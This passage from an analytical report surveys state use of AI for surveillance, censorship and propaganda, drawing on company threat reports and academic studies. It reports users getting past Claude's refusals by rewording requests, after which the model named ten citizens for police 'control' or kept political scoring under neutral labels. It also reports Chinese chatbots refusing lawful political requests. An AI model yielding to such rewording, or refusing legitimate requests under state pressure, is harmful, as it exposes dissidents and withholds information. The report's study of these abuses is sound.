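OpenAI's cases from 2025 mostly concern plans. *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and correct code for a monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to join protests about human rights in China, and its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these claims or tell whether anyone had ever run the tool. The code most often specified Llama 3.1 8B for the analysis, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024 and that runs on a good desktop computer.

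Later that year, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described a user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for tracking "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-west China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when such people travelled. Another user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either system. The promotional material is weaker evidence of what officials want than the proposal, because it shows only what a contractor thought they might buy.

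### Sorting people in bulk

The Iranian unit that built the interface for Arman claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. That is about one in 14,000 of the country's roughly 90 million people, or some 17 new profiles a day. The unit is part of an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces, which could manage that many without any AI. The figure also comes from the unit itself, and officials have reasons to exaggerate how much they do.

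AI probably saved more work when the unit had to pick a few accounts out of many. The unit analyzed who was connected to whom in 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. A small model could process all of those tweets for less than two dollars. It's less clear how useful the list was, since accounts that openly oppose the regime are easy to find and the unit may already have known about many of the 39.

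Private firms sell this kind of sorting too. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude social media posts from Iran and the Persian Gulf in batches of about 25. For each author, Claude returned a location, a political leaning and one of six demographic labels (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. The platform also produced briefings in formal Arabic, written like government reports, which suggests that the intended customers were Gulf states.

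This was a pilot, and nothing is known about how often Claude's guesses were right. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts but, as far as Anthropic could tell, had not used them on real targets. An S2T brochure, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories obtained in 2023 from files leaked from the Colombian military, suggests what the firm planned to do with them. It advertised fake accounts that would enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect the lists of members and then try to break into the members' devices. This is one of the few cases in which outside reporting supports Anthropic's account of what a user was doing.

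An operation against Uyghurs in Syria had gone much further. Its main targets were armed Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China regards as terrorists. The operator used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and mapped people's contacts. It also picked out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The records included whether someone still had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that an operator could exploit this information only by working with the security services inside China.

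The operator spoke no Arabic but spent several days trying to recruit informants, offering them money to report on the units. Claude scored the candidates, drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and advised on what to write next. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary. It declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas.

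Ball imagined police running hundreds of AI personas to get into protest groups, but the Syrian operation needed only one person with a good interpreter. It is not known whether anyone accepted the money. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security body itself. Many governments would try to recruit informants inside an armed group they feared, so this part of the operation looks more like ordinary espionage than repression. But the methods for finding vulnerable soldiers work equally well for finding vulnerable journalists, and the same operator also monitored Uyghur journalists abroad and drew up plans to harass them.

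In another case, a user linked to Iran built an automated tool to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The user already had a list of targets, and the tool added details about them.

Unlike any of these users, the Israeli military has tried to train its own model on the communications it intercepts. In March 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was building a language model from a vast collection of intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages, most of them from Palestinians in the occupied territories. The unit wanted a system that could answer questions about the people it monitors and work with the spoken dialects that commercial models of the time handled badly. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish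 whether it had started using it.

Israel is not an autocracy in the sense used here, though Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in elections for the government whose army reads their messages. The project also shows how a state can get around the problem of frightened people writing insincere posts. A state that has recorded private phone calls for years can train AI on them without asking anyone's permission, and those calls are a better record of how people talk than anything they publish.

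### Office routines

Much of what Chinese officials did with Claude was routine office work, such as summarising the news, filling in templates and sending daily reports to their supervisors. Anthropic traced one group of accounts to three users. It believes one was connected to a municipal cyber police unit, one was a student at a police academy and one was connected to a local state security bureau, but it gives no confidence level for these attributions.

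The cyber police unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to follow public opinion inside China. Its system gathered posts, queried a government surveillance database and produced daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. It tracked accounts including "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", run by the dissident Li Ying, who republishes protest footage and censored news from China. The daily reports were already routine, but a monitoring dashboard the unit wanted was still being tested.

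The police academy student asked Claude to process a weekly "stability maintenance" report, and Claude refused. After the student reworded the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for what the Chinese security services call "control". It assigned each of them to a category, such as people to stop from filing petitions, people to summon for a coercive talk, or people whose movements and messages needed close monitoring. Petitioners take a grievance, often about a local official, to a higher authority, so they are usually asking the state for help rather than trying to overthrow it.

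This is the clearest case in the report of someone using a model to help decide what the police should do to named individuals. Its practical effect is hard to judge, because the user was a student and nobody outside the Chinese police knows whether an officer acted on the document.

The state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. The briefings described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. The bureau also asked for details of overseas events, including the starting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Claude complied over many sessions. The bureau then wrote up the procedure as a manual, which included an instruction telling Claude to act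 as an intelligence analyst serving the state. With the manual, other officers can follow the same steps, even with a different model.

Another Chinese operation used Claude to turn foreign news into briefings for officials. Claude scored each item by political sensitivity, replaced "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities", put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations", and in some documents recommended action that only a state could take. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor ran this for government clients. The system was live and handled 15 to 30 articles on an ordinary day, which one person could read in a morning, and sometimes more. Anthropic found no new capability here but considered the case notable because the user had built the model so thoroughly into a bureaucratic process.

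In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts with similar interests. The users asked about petitioners, protests and crowd movements in Shanghai, using terms typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. They asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT answered with about 500 words of general advice on storing data and did not explain how to collect it. The cyber police and state security users in Anthropic's report also kept watch lists of "key persons".

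A Chinese desk reportedly gathered intelligence on religious groups. It compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some targets were public figures and others were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The files gave birth dates, birthplaces and dates of immigration, and each had a section on scandals and other points of leverage. The users also collected floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic believes they were aligned with the Chinese government, and one of them mentioned being an information security officer for the state.

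According to Anthropic, this unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. If that is right, it is the best evidence so far that a language model has replaced intelligence staff rather than just helped them. But Anthropic doesn't say how many people worked there before. Its detailed account describes one operator running four lines of work at once and doesn't explain how the teams shrank. The investigations may also be unreliable. Even 2,000 a month would mean more than 90 every working day. Unless the office had a large staff, most would reach a superior without a proper check, and an error in a file on how to pressure someone could ruin the wrong person's life.

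### China's own models

American companies cannot see what Chinese agencies do with Chinese models. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, studied those systems from outside in its December 2025 report, *The Party's AI*. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) introduces the report on ASPI's own site, The Strategist, and presents it as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party is already using generative AI to deepen repression.

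ASPI found AI at every stage of criminal justice in China. Police use it to watch public places and choose whom to investigate, courts use it to draft documents, and prisons use it to monitor inmates. The central government is also pressing courts to use it to recommend judgments and sentences. ASPI worries that defendants will find it harder to appeal against a recommendation that nobody can explain. The software could also speed up cases, which would help a state that wants to prosecute more people with the same number of judges. It can hardly make acquittals much rarer, because Chinese courts already convict nearly everyone they try.

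General-purpose models have little Uyghur or Tibetan text to learn from, and commercial developers have few customers who would pay for a model that handles either language well. This has given speakers of these languages some accidental protection from AI surveillance. According to ASPI, the Chinese state is now funding models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages in text, audio and video, and has begun to test some of them.

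Much of this evidence comes from official plans, research projects and procurement documents. A tender for courtroom software proves that a court wanted to buy it, but not that judges use it or that it works. The documents on minority languages are more informative than most because they state the purpose of the research, but a project to understand spoken Uyghur may still be years from doing so reliably.

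OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. The campaign consisted mostly of online harassment and propaganda, but the status reports also mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mainly with Chinese open-weight models that the police ran themselves. Teams in the user's province had reportedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition system called YOLOv8, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If this is true, the police were using language models from 2024 and early 2025, and better ones have since become available for free.

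One of the reports mentioned 300 operators working on the campaign in that province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. These police had AI for profiling and translation but still employed hundreds of people. Online harassment takes a lot of labour, so the figure doesn't contradict the account of the shrinking religious affairs desk. But it suggests that a security service may use AI to do more with its existing staff rather than to save money.

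### Fewer analysts, familiar targets

Several of these operations crossed borders. Transnational repression is a government's surveillance, intimidation or coercion of people living abroad. It used to require staff who were hard to find, such as a police officer who could read Syrian Arabic or a programmer who could build a database of exiles. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), from the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, examines what changed in Anthropic's cases. The anoni.net community summarizes the analysis in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

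The researchers say AI lowers the cost of such work because it can replace some of the linguists, trained analysts and software engineers once needed. They also stress how much information diaspora communities leave in public, on social media, in databases and on their organisations' websites. Exile groups, for example, have to advertise their meetings to attract people. A human analyst could always have read those announcements, but a model can combine them with thousands of other pieces of information to work out who knows whom, where they live and what might be used against them.

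Agencies have also built models into fixed procedures, so that a few employees can supervise partly automated reports. The researchers point out that the results can support physical action, such as following people, coercing them, recruiting informants or disrupting an organisation's work. Venue details for a march in Vancouver, for example, are more useful for such action than for writing about the march. But the researchers note that Anthropic's report does not show that this reconnaissance led to any physical attack.

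Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support him, since nearly all the targets were people these governments have long pursued, such as Tibetans, Uyghurs, Falun Gong members, Hong Kong democrats and Iranian exiles. The main exception is Mali, where Lakana 360 covers everyone with a phone rather than only known opponents.

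The published cases are skewed in both directions. They cover users who chose an American model and got caught, some of whom used a VPN because the company doesn't serve their country. A careful agency that runs open-weight models on its own machines would never appear in a company's report, so there must be more AI surveillance than these cases suggest. But Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and OpenAI described its 2025 cases as a limited snapshot of individual users, not evidence that institutions had adopted its models on a large scale.

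These reports rest on conversations that outsiders cannot inspect, and the companies have interests of their own. OpenAI presents its work against Chinese users as part of a contest between "democratic AI" and its autocratic rival, with its own competitors on the other side. The cases still deserve to be taken seriously, and other evidence supports some of them. OpenAI found posts, fake accounts and an old harassment website that matched what the Chinese police user had described. But more sources are needed. The Citizen Lab researchers' agreement with Anthropic's report is not independent confirmation, because they drew every case they discussed from that report.

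Evidence about what happened to the targets is the scarcest. The Chinese police user's reports claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to lose followers, post less or give up entirely, but AI was only one of the tools involved. The user also described officers making false accusations against suspects to their employers and landlords, which doesn't require AI. In earlier interviews by the Citizen Lab researchers, people who had faced digital threats from governments abroad spoke of fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or withdrawn from activism. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* likewise warns that self-censorship is becoming normal among people who fear being watched. If so, a government can benefit from AI surveillance before it arrests anybody, and even if the system works less well than people believe. No study has yet separated the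 fear that AI adds from the fear that older methods already created.

Well-known exiles have withstood these campaigns better than the police reports imply. Li Ying appears as a target in three sets of cases, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. His account was still active at the end of November 2025, and Anthropic still called it prominent the following September. Li is out of reach of the Chinese police. The same user who described the campaign against him also told ChatGPT about a young woman inside China whom the authorities arrested and interrogated on suspicion of posting a single tweet in support of Taiwan.

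## How far can AI automate censorship?

Censorship is meant to stop people from reading forbidden material, and AI can help with this in three places. On a social media platform, software scores each post, and the company then publishes it, hides it from most users, deletes it or asks an employee to decide. In the network, equipment at phone and internet companies cuts connections to forbidden sites. In a chatbot, the developer's training and filters determine which questions get a proper answer. Language models have changed platform censorship a great deal and network censorship very little, and chatbots have given governments something new to censor.

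### Reading posts for meaning

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi and "immortality". The message stayed on the sender's desktop computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

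A list of banned words could have done this once someone added "immortality" to it. Chinese companies keep very long lists. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms. But a list catches only the phrases a censor has thought of. People who could not mention 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, wrote "May 35th" instead, so the censors had to add that to the list too.

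A language model can identify text to censor from a description of the topic. If an operator tells it to flag jokes about the leader's age, it may flag a story about an old tortoise that won't leave the pond, even though the story contains no banned words. Older classifiers could also go beyond exact words, but they usually needed thousands of labelled examples of each new topic, and people might have stopped sharing the joke by the time a company had collected them.

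Someone in China has been using language models to sort articles by meaning. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, found the evidence on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. The 300-gigabyte dataset holds about 133,000 items, according to the citizen-media site Global Voices. China Media Project (2025), a research group, examined a small part of it. Each article comes with the same instruction, which tells a language model to act as a meticulous annotator for "public sentiment management" and to put the article into one of 38 categories. Some categories are harmless, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority cover military matters, current affairs and "social developments", which include emergencies, social problems and disputes over people's livelihoods. One article gave advice to the families of people whom the Shanghai police had detained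 without charge.

TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that the dataset's instructions singled out political satire, including historical analogies aimed at current leaders. One item was an anecdote about how quickly power fades, based on the idiom "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A keyword list would be useless for catching this kind of item, because words like "tree" and "monkeys" are not political in themselves.

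The leak is limited evidence. The instruction is for sorting articles and doesn't order anyone to delete them. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu wrote it or what it was for, and noticed that stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two categories. Nobody has shown how often the model sorted articles correctly.

Pictures used to be a good way to get past keyword filters, but they are becoming less effective. For the ASPI report *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested four Chinese and two American models on about 200 images. Most showed one of 12 sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong demonstrations, and the rest were controls. The researchers asked each model to describe each picture and explain its likely meaning in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. When shown a march in support of the Dalai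 Lama, Alibaba's Qwen linked it in English to the struggle for Tibetan autonomy. In Traditional Chinese, it described the picture briefly and devoted most of its answer to the inviolability of China's territory.

A model that changes the subject like this has evidently recognised what is in the picture, and a platform could use the same ability to flag it. But the researchers tested chatbots rather than any platform's filters, so their results don't show how many forbidden pictures get through. The tests also found that a censor can block too much. Through Alibaba's own service, Qwen failed to answer 15% of the prompts in a control group made up mostly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and rallies by Indian farmers.

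Baidu sells a system that combines these abilities. Its models screen text, images, audio and live video. Depending on how likely an item is to break the rules, the system blocks it, slows its spread or queues it for a human reviewer. Repeat offenders build up a risk score. ByteDance also screens videos before Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, recommends them widely. Slowing a post's spread is harder to notice than deleting it, because the person who posted it may conclude that nobody was interested.

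Human reviewers cost far more per message than a model. Ryan and colleagues collected 100 Chinese job adverts for content reviewers from 2025 and found that the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. At the model price and reading speed assumed earlier, $630, the midpoint of that range, would pay for a model to read 210 million short messages or for a person to read about 127,000. Even if the instructions sent with each message made the text ten times as long, the model would still read more than 160 times as many messages as the person.

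Companies still hire human reviewers. They advertise for people with "political acumen" and a feel for what is about to become sensitive, and sometimes for people who know Uyghur or Tibetan. Reviewers handle satire, coded language and other borderline cases, and report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce companies' dependence on reviewers. The adverts they studied show what companies thought they needed in 2025, which may be more than they need now. But if the party has not yet settled on a line about a scandal, no model can work it out from the text of a post.

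Law says nobody knows whether AI has done much to reduce the cost of stability maintenance in China, and cites a Taiwanese estimate that the state spent 1.33 trillion yuan on it in 2019, more than its official military budget. That figure covers public security as a whole, so even large savings on reviewers might barely show up in it.

### Blocking the network

In September 2025, hacktivists published 572 gibibytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, a company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) lists deployments in China, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia. The company's main product sits at telecom operators and can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Other modules let security agencies look up who is using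 a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that people use to get round blocks. According to the campaign group Justice For Myanmar, cited on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* page, the junta has this equipment in 26 data centres and can watch some 33.4 million users.

Much of this needs no AI. Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million website names from the files and tested them from inside China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. In China, they looked for the false numerical addresses that the firewall returns when a computer looks up a banned site. In the other countries, they checked whether the connection broke off after the computer sent the site's name, which is usually unencrypted even when what follows is encrypted. They found 298,955 blocked names that were missing from the two lists researchers normally use. Both kinds of blocking need only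 a list of names, which censors have used for decades.

AI is more useful against people who try to get round the lists. Lantern, summarising a study of the leak by the research group InterSecLab, says that Geedge's product includes traffic classifiers that use machine learning. Such software can often recognise a VPN from the size and timing of data packets without reading their contents. Law, drawing on the same study, adds that the system scores behaviour and flags suspicious users, and that human analysts review the alerts and adjust its sensitivity. These tools don't need a language model, which would have little to read on a network where most content is encrypted. The Geedge files are good evidence that China exports censorship, but they contain little about what language models have added to it.

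Russia and Iran rely more than China does on censoring at the network level, because their citizens have made more use of foreign platforms, which a government can block but cannot remove individual posts from. Under a 2019 law, Russia installed its own filtering equipment at internet providers, and has since used it to slow down Twitter. In 2023, its regulator launched Oculus, an image-recognition system that was supposed to check about 200,000 pictures a day for banned content, a small number for a country of more than 140 million people. Iran also blocks many foreign platforms, and during the protests of November 2019 it cut most of the country off from the global internet for about a week. A shutdown requires no AI, but it cuts off businesses along with protesters. AI could let such governments censor more selectively, but mainly on platforms whose owners obey them.

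### Making companies do the work

China makes platform owners responsible for what users post. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can fine or shut down companies that fail in this duty. Since March 2022, its rules have also covered recommendation algorithms, which must follow "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", usually by favouring stories of national achievement and praise for party policy.

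Generative AI came under similar rules in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before public release. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. The registry lets the regulator refuse a chatbot before anyone can use it, an opportunity it never had with individual posts. The regulator also checks models after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their filters for political content.

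Ryan and colleagues explain that a national standard issued in 2025 sets numerical requirements for applying the principles. Developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test each model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must decline at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and fewer than 5% of the harmless ones. A companion set of test questions, released in 2024, includes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" and classes it as a violation of socialist values.

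These obligations have created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built filters for their own platforms and now sell them to smaller companies, which would struggle to build anything as good. Tencent's tools can check group messages and nicknames in office software. The state therefore benefits from suppliers competing to make censorship cheaper, and private companies pay for much of the work.

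### What chatbots leave out

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

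The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models probably don't do badly on the sensitive ones just because they are weaker. Different training text could also explain the gap. ChatGLM's low rate is consistent with an effect of regulation, since the researchers tested a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. But this is only one early model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that the rules caused the refusals.

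Some of the censorship is in the model and some is in software around it. Ryan and colleagues could separate the two because independent companies also host Chinese open-weight models. Through Alibaba's service, Qwen responded to fewer than 30% of the sensitive images. When an American company hosted the model, it responded to 98% of the prompts in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Alibaba's filter therefore accounted for nearly all the blocking in English. In Chinese, the model still refused many prompts without the filter, so anyone who downloads it gets those refusals too.

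*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) directly studied the filters surrounding the models. In March 2025, the researchers put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated each test five times and decrypted the traffic that reached their own computers. The services blocked some questions immediately, some after a web search and some while the answer was appearing on the screen. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the service then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, DeepSeek 88 and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. Doubao may have censored more than this, because the study did not count refusals learned in training.

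The filters on questions were very consistent, but those on answers were not. Counting each service separately, the researchers found that services blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but to only 29 all five times. Someone who asks again may therefore get an answer. The companies' use of these filters suggests that they don't trust training alone to satisfy the regulator.

A chatbot can also omit information without refusing to answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) could compare the two. The study asked the model to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. It gave no answer on 12 (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning used key terms from the question but the answer used none of them. This never happened with 20 control topics. The measure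 is crude, because it counts an honest paraphrase as suppression and misses an answer that repeats every key term but distorts the facts.

Newer versions can be stricter. According to Global Voices, the original R1 answered questions about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail, while an update four months later gave less detail and defended the official position more firmly. Some Chinese models also recited China's official positions instead of answering when asked about human rights or opposition in another country, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026).

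American models can pick up some of this bias from their training data. Fortune (2026) described an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on almost no Chinese state media. After further training on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The researchers also got several Claude and GPT models to reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. A government can therefore influence models it doesn't regulate by removing criticism from the internet and publishing its own articles in place of that criticism.

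### Criticism and organising

Chinese censors have traditionally tolerated some complaints. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies often survived, but censors tended to remove posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government. In Kuran's terms, the censors cared less about *x*, what people privately believed, than about *S*, how many others they expected to join them.

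Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether chatbots make the same distinction. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising people and others only for help expressing an opinion, and each either supported or opposed the government. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The researchers gave the requests to ten models, including recent versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

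In English, those four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of otherwise identical ones set in a foreign democracy. They refused 28.5% of those set in invented places, so unfamiliar city names do not explain the gap. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of the foreign ones.

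The Chinese models were also much more likely to refuse requests to organise (60%) than requests that only expressed a view (33%). They refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, but the gap between China and other countries shrank by 42 percentage points. Evasive answers rose from 2% to 23%, so counting only refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

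Yet the Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, even though three of the four correctly classified such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when asked. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because they could be punished for refusing too little. A simpler possible explanation is that developers are just doing what the official standard's test requires. The standard's largest group of risks includes criticism of the party leadership, and the companion test set even classes as a violation a question about how citizens can criticise policy without breaking the law.

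Liu and colleagues argue that such broad refusal deprives the ruler of information, because complaints reveal grievances and corrupt officials. The loss may be smaller than they imply, since a chatbot company can save blocked questions for the police, just as a platform can save posts. The ruler still loses the questions people stop asking once they learn they won't get an answer.

### Does censorship work?

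In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those students never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on foreign news. Another group got the same access, along with small rewards over a few months for answering quiz questions about articles in foreign media. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended, and it changed what they knew, what they thought of the government and what they planned to do. But they passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many more people gained access to the open internet.

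Suddenly blocking something people already use can have the opposite effect. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block led millions of users to get VPNs. Most had shown little interest in politics and only wanted Instagram back. But the VPNs also gave them access to other blocked sites, and many went on to join Twitter and Facebook, read banned Wikipedia pages and discuss the protests.

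The students were used to doing without foreign news, while the Instagram users lost something they opened every day. Censorship seems to work best on people who don't notice what is missing, and AI makes it easier to remove material without their noticing. If a platform can find and remove one joke about immortality, there is less need to block a whole app. Platforms can also remove posts sooner. When King, Pan and Roberts did their research, censors made most deletions within a day of the post, whereas Ryan and colleagues describe systems that delete banned material within seconds. Faster deletion means that fewer people see the post or know there was anything to look for.

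The quizzes worked because they exposed students to foreign news they would not have looked for. An uncensored chatbot might do the same for someone who asks an ordinary question about house prices or a relative's arrest. China's rules prevent this before most people know it is possible, though whether chatbots can change political beliefs is a separate question from whether they withhold facts.

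### The digital dictator's dilemma

The political scientist Eddie Yang argued in the paper on the "digital dictator's dilemma" mentioned earlier that censorship ruins the data a censor's AI needs. Using data on censorship in China, Yang found that AI censored new posts less accurately the more repression there had already been. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they really thought. This would be a serious weakness, because a regime most needs its censors during a crisis.

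One remedy is to train the model on text from abroad, where people write more freely. Yang found that this can help, so open societies may unintentionally improve the tools of closed ones. Law doubts that it helps enough, because political slang on Weibo differs from the language of Western platforms. He cites simulations in which extra data did not make up for the bias. He advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't collect new code words from them.

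Platforms can also train censorship models on the posts they delete, each labelled with the reviewer's decision. These data include only what people dared to write, but code words are useful to dissidents only if many people understand them, and by then reviewers have usually seen posts that use them. General-purpose language models also require far fewer examples, since an operator can explain a new code word to them in a sentence.

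Censors still have to learn what a code word or symbol means before they can tell a model to look for it. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a keyword filter to match. A current model could find pictures of these sheets as soon as an official asked for them, but the official would first have to realise that blank paper had become a form of protest, and by then many people would have seen it.

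## Does AI propaganda change what people believe?

Language models should be well suited to producing propaganda, since they can write a thousand posts in the time a person needs for a few. But to change minds, a government must also get people to see its propaganda, and the propaganda must then alter what they believe or do. AI could make production almost free without helping much with either step. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, argues that influence can be measured only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done anyway. Few accounts of propaganda campaigns include that comparison.

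### Writing it

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which described its surveillance cases, also covers nine influence operations, meaning deceptive or covert efforts to shape public opinion. Three accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. They used Claude to turn official intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, and also for campaign plans, manuals, invented personas, lists of targets and organising the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. One of the three bodies, based in a seminary in Mashhad, ran a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult"). Dozens of activists there rewrote the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. The network then paid to spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, so Iranians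 were among its targets.

Russian state media used Claude to prepare news copy. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik's Telegram channel and the RIA Novosti news agency. Other outlets then repeated them, so a single claim looked as if several newsrooms had confirmed it. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. An employee of another state outlet used Claude to write captions, tickers and voiceovers for live television, at least one of which aired.

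In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user ran the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station that passed for local. Claude wrote scripts for it, along with staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also helped score employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. This helped the employer check on its propagandists, who can shirk like any other officials. When Claude described the scoring as political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept them.

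An operation that Anthropic links with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials aimed at a narrower audience. Its user maintained a Claude persona called "Deadshot", with standing instructions to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operation managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports. It also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, on condition that neither speech mentioned the Emirates.

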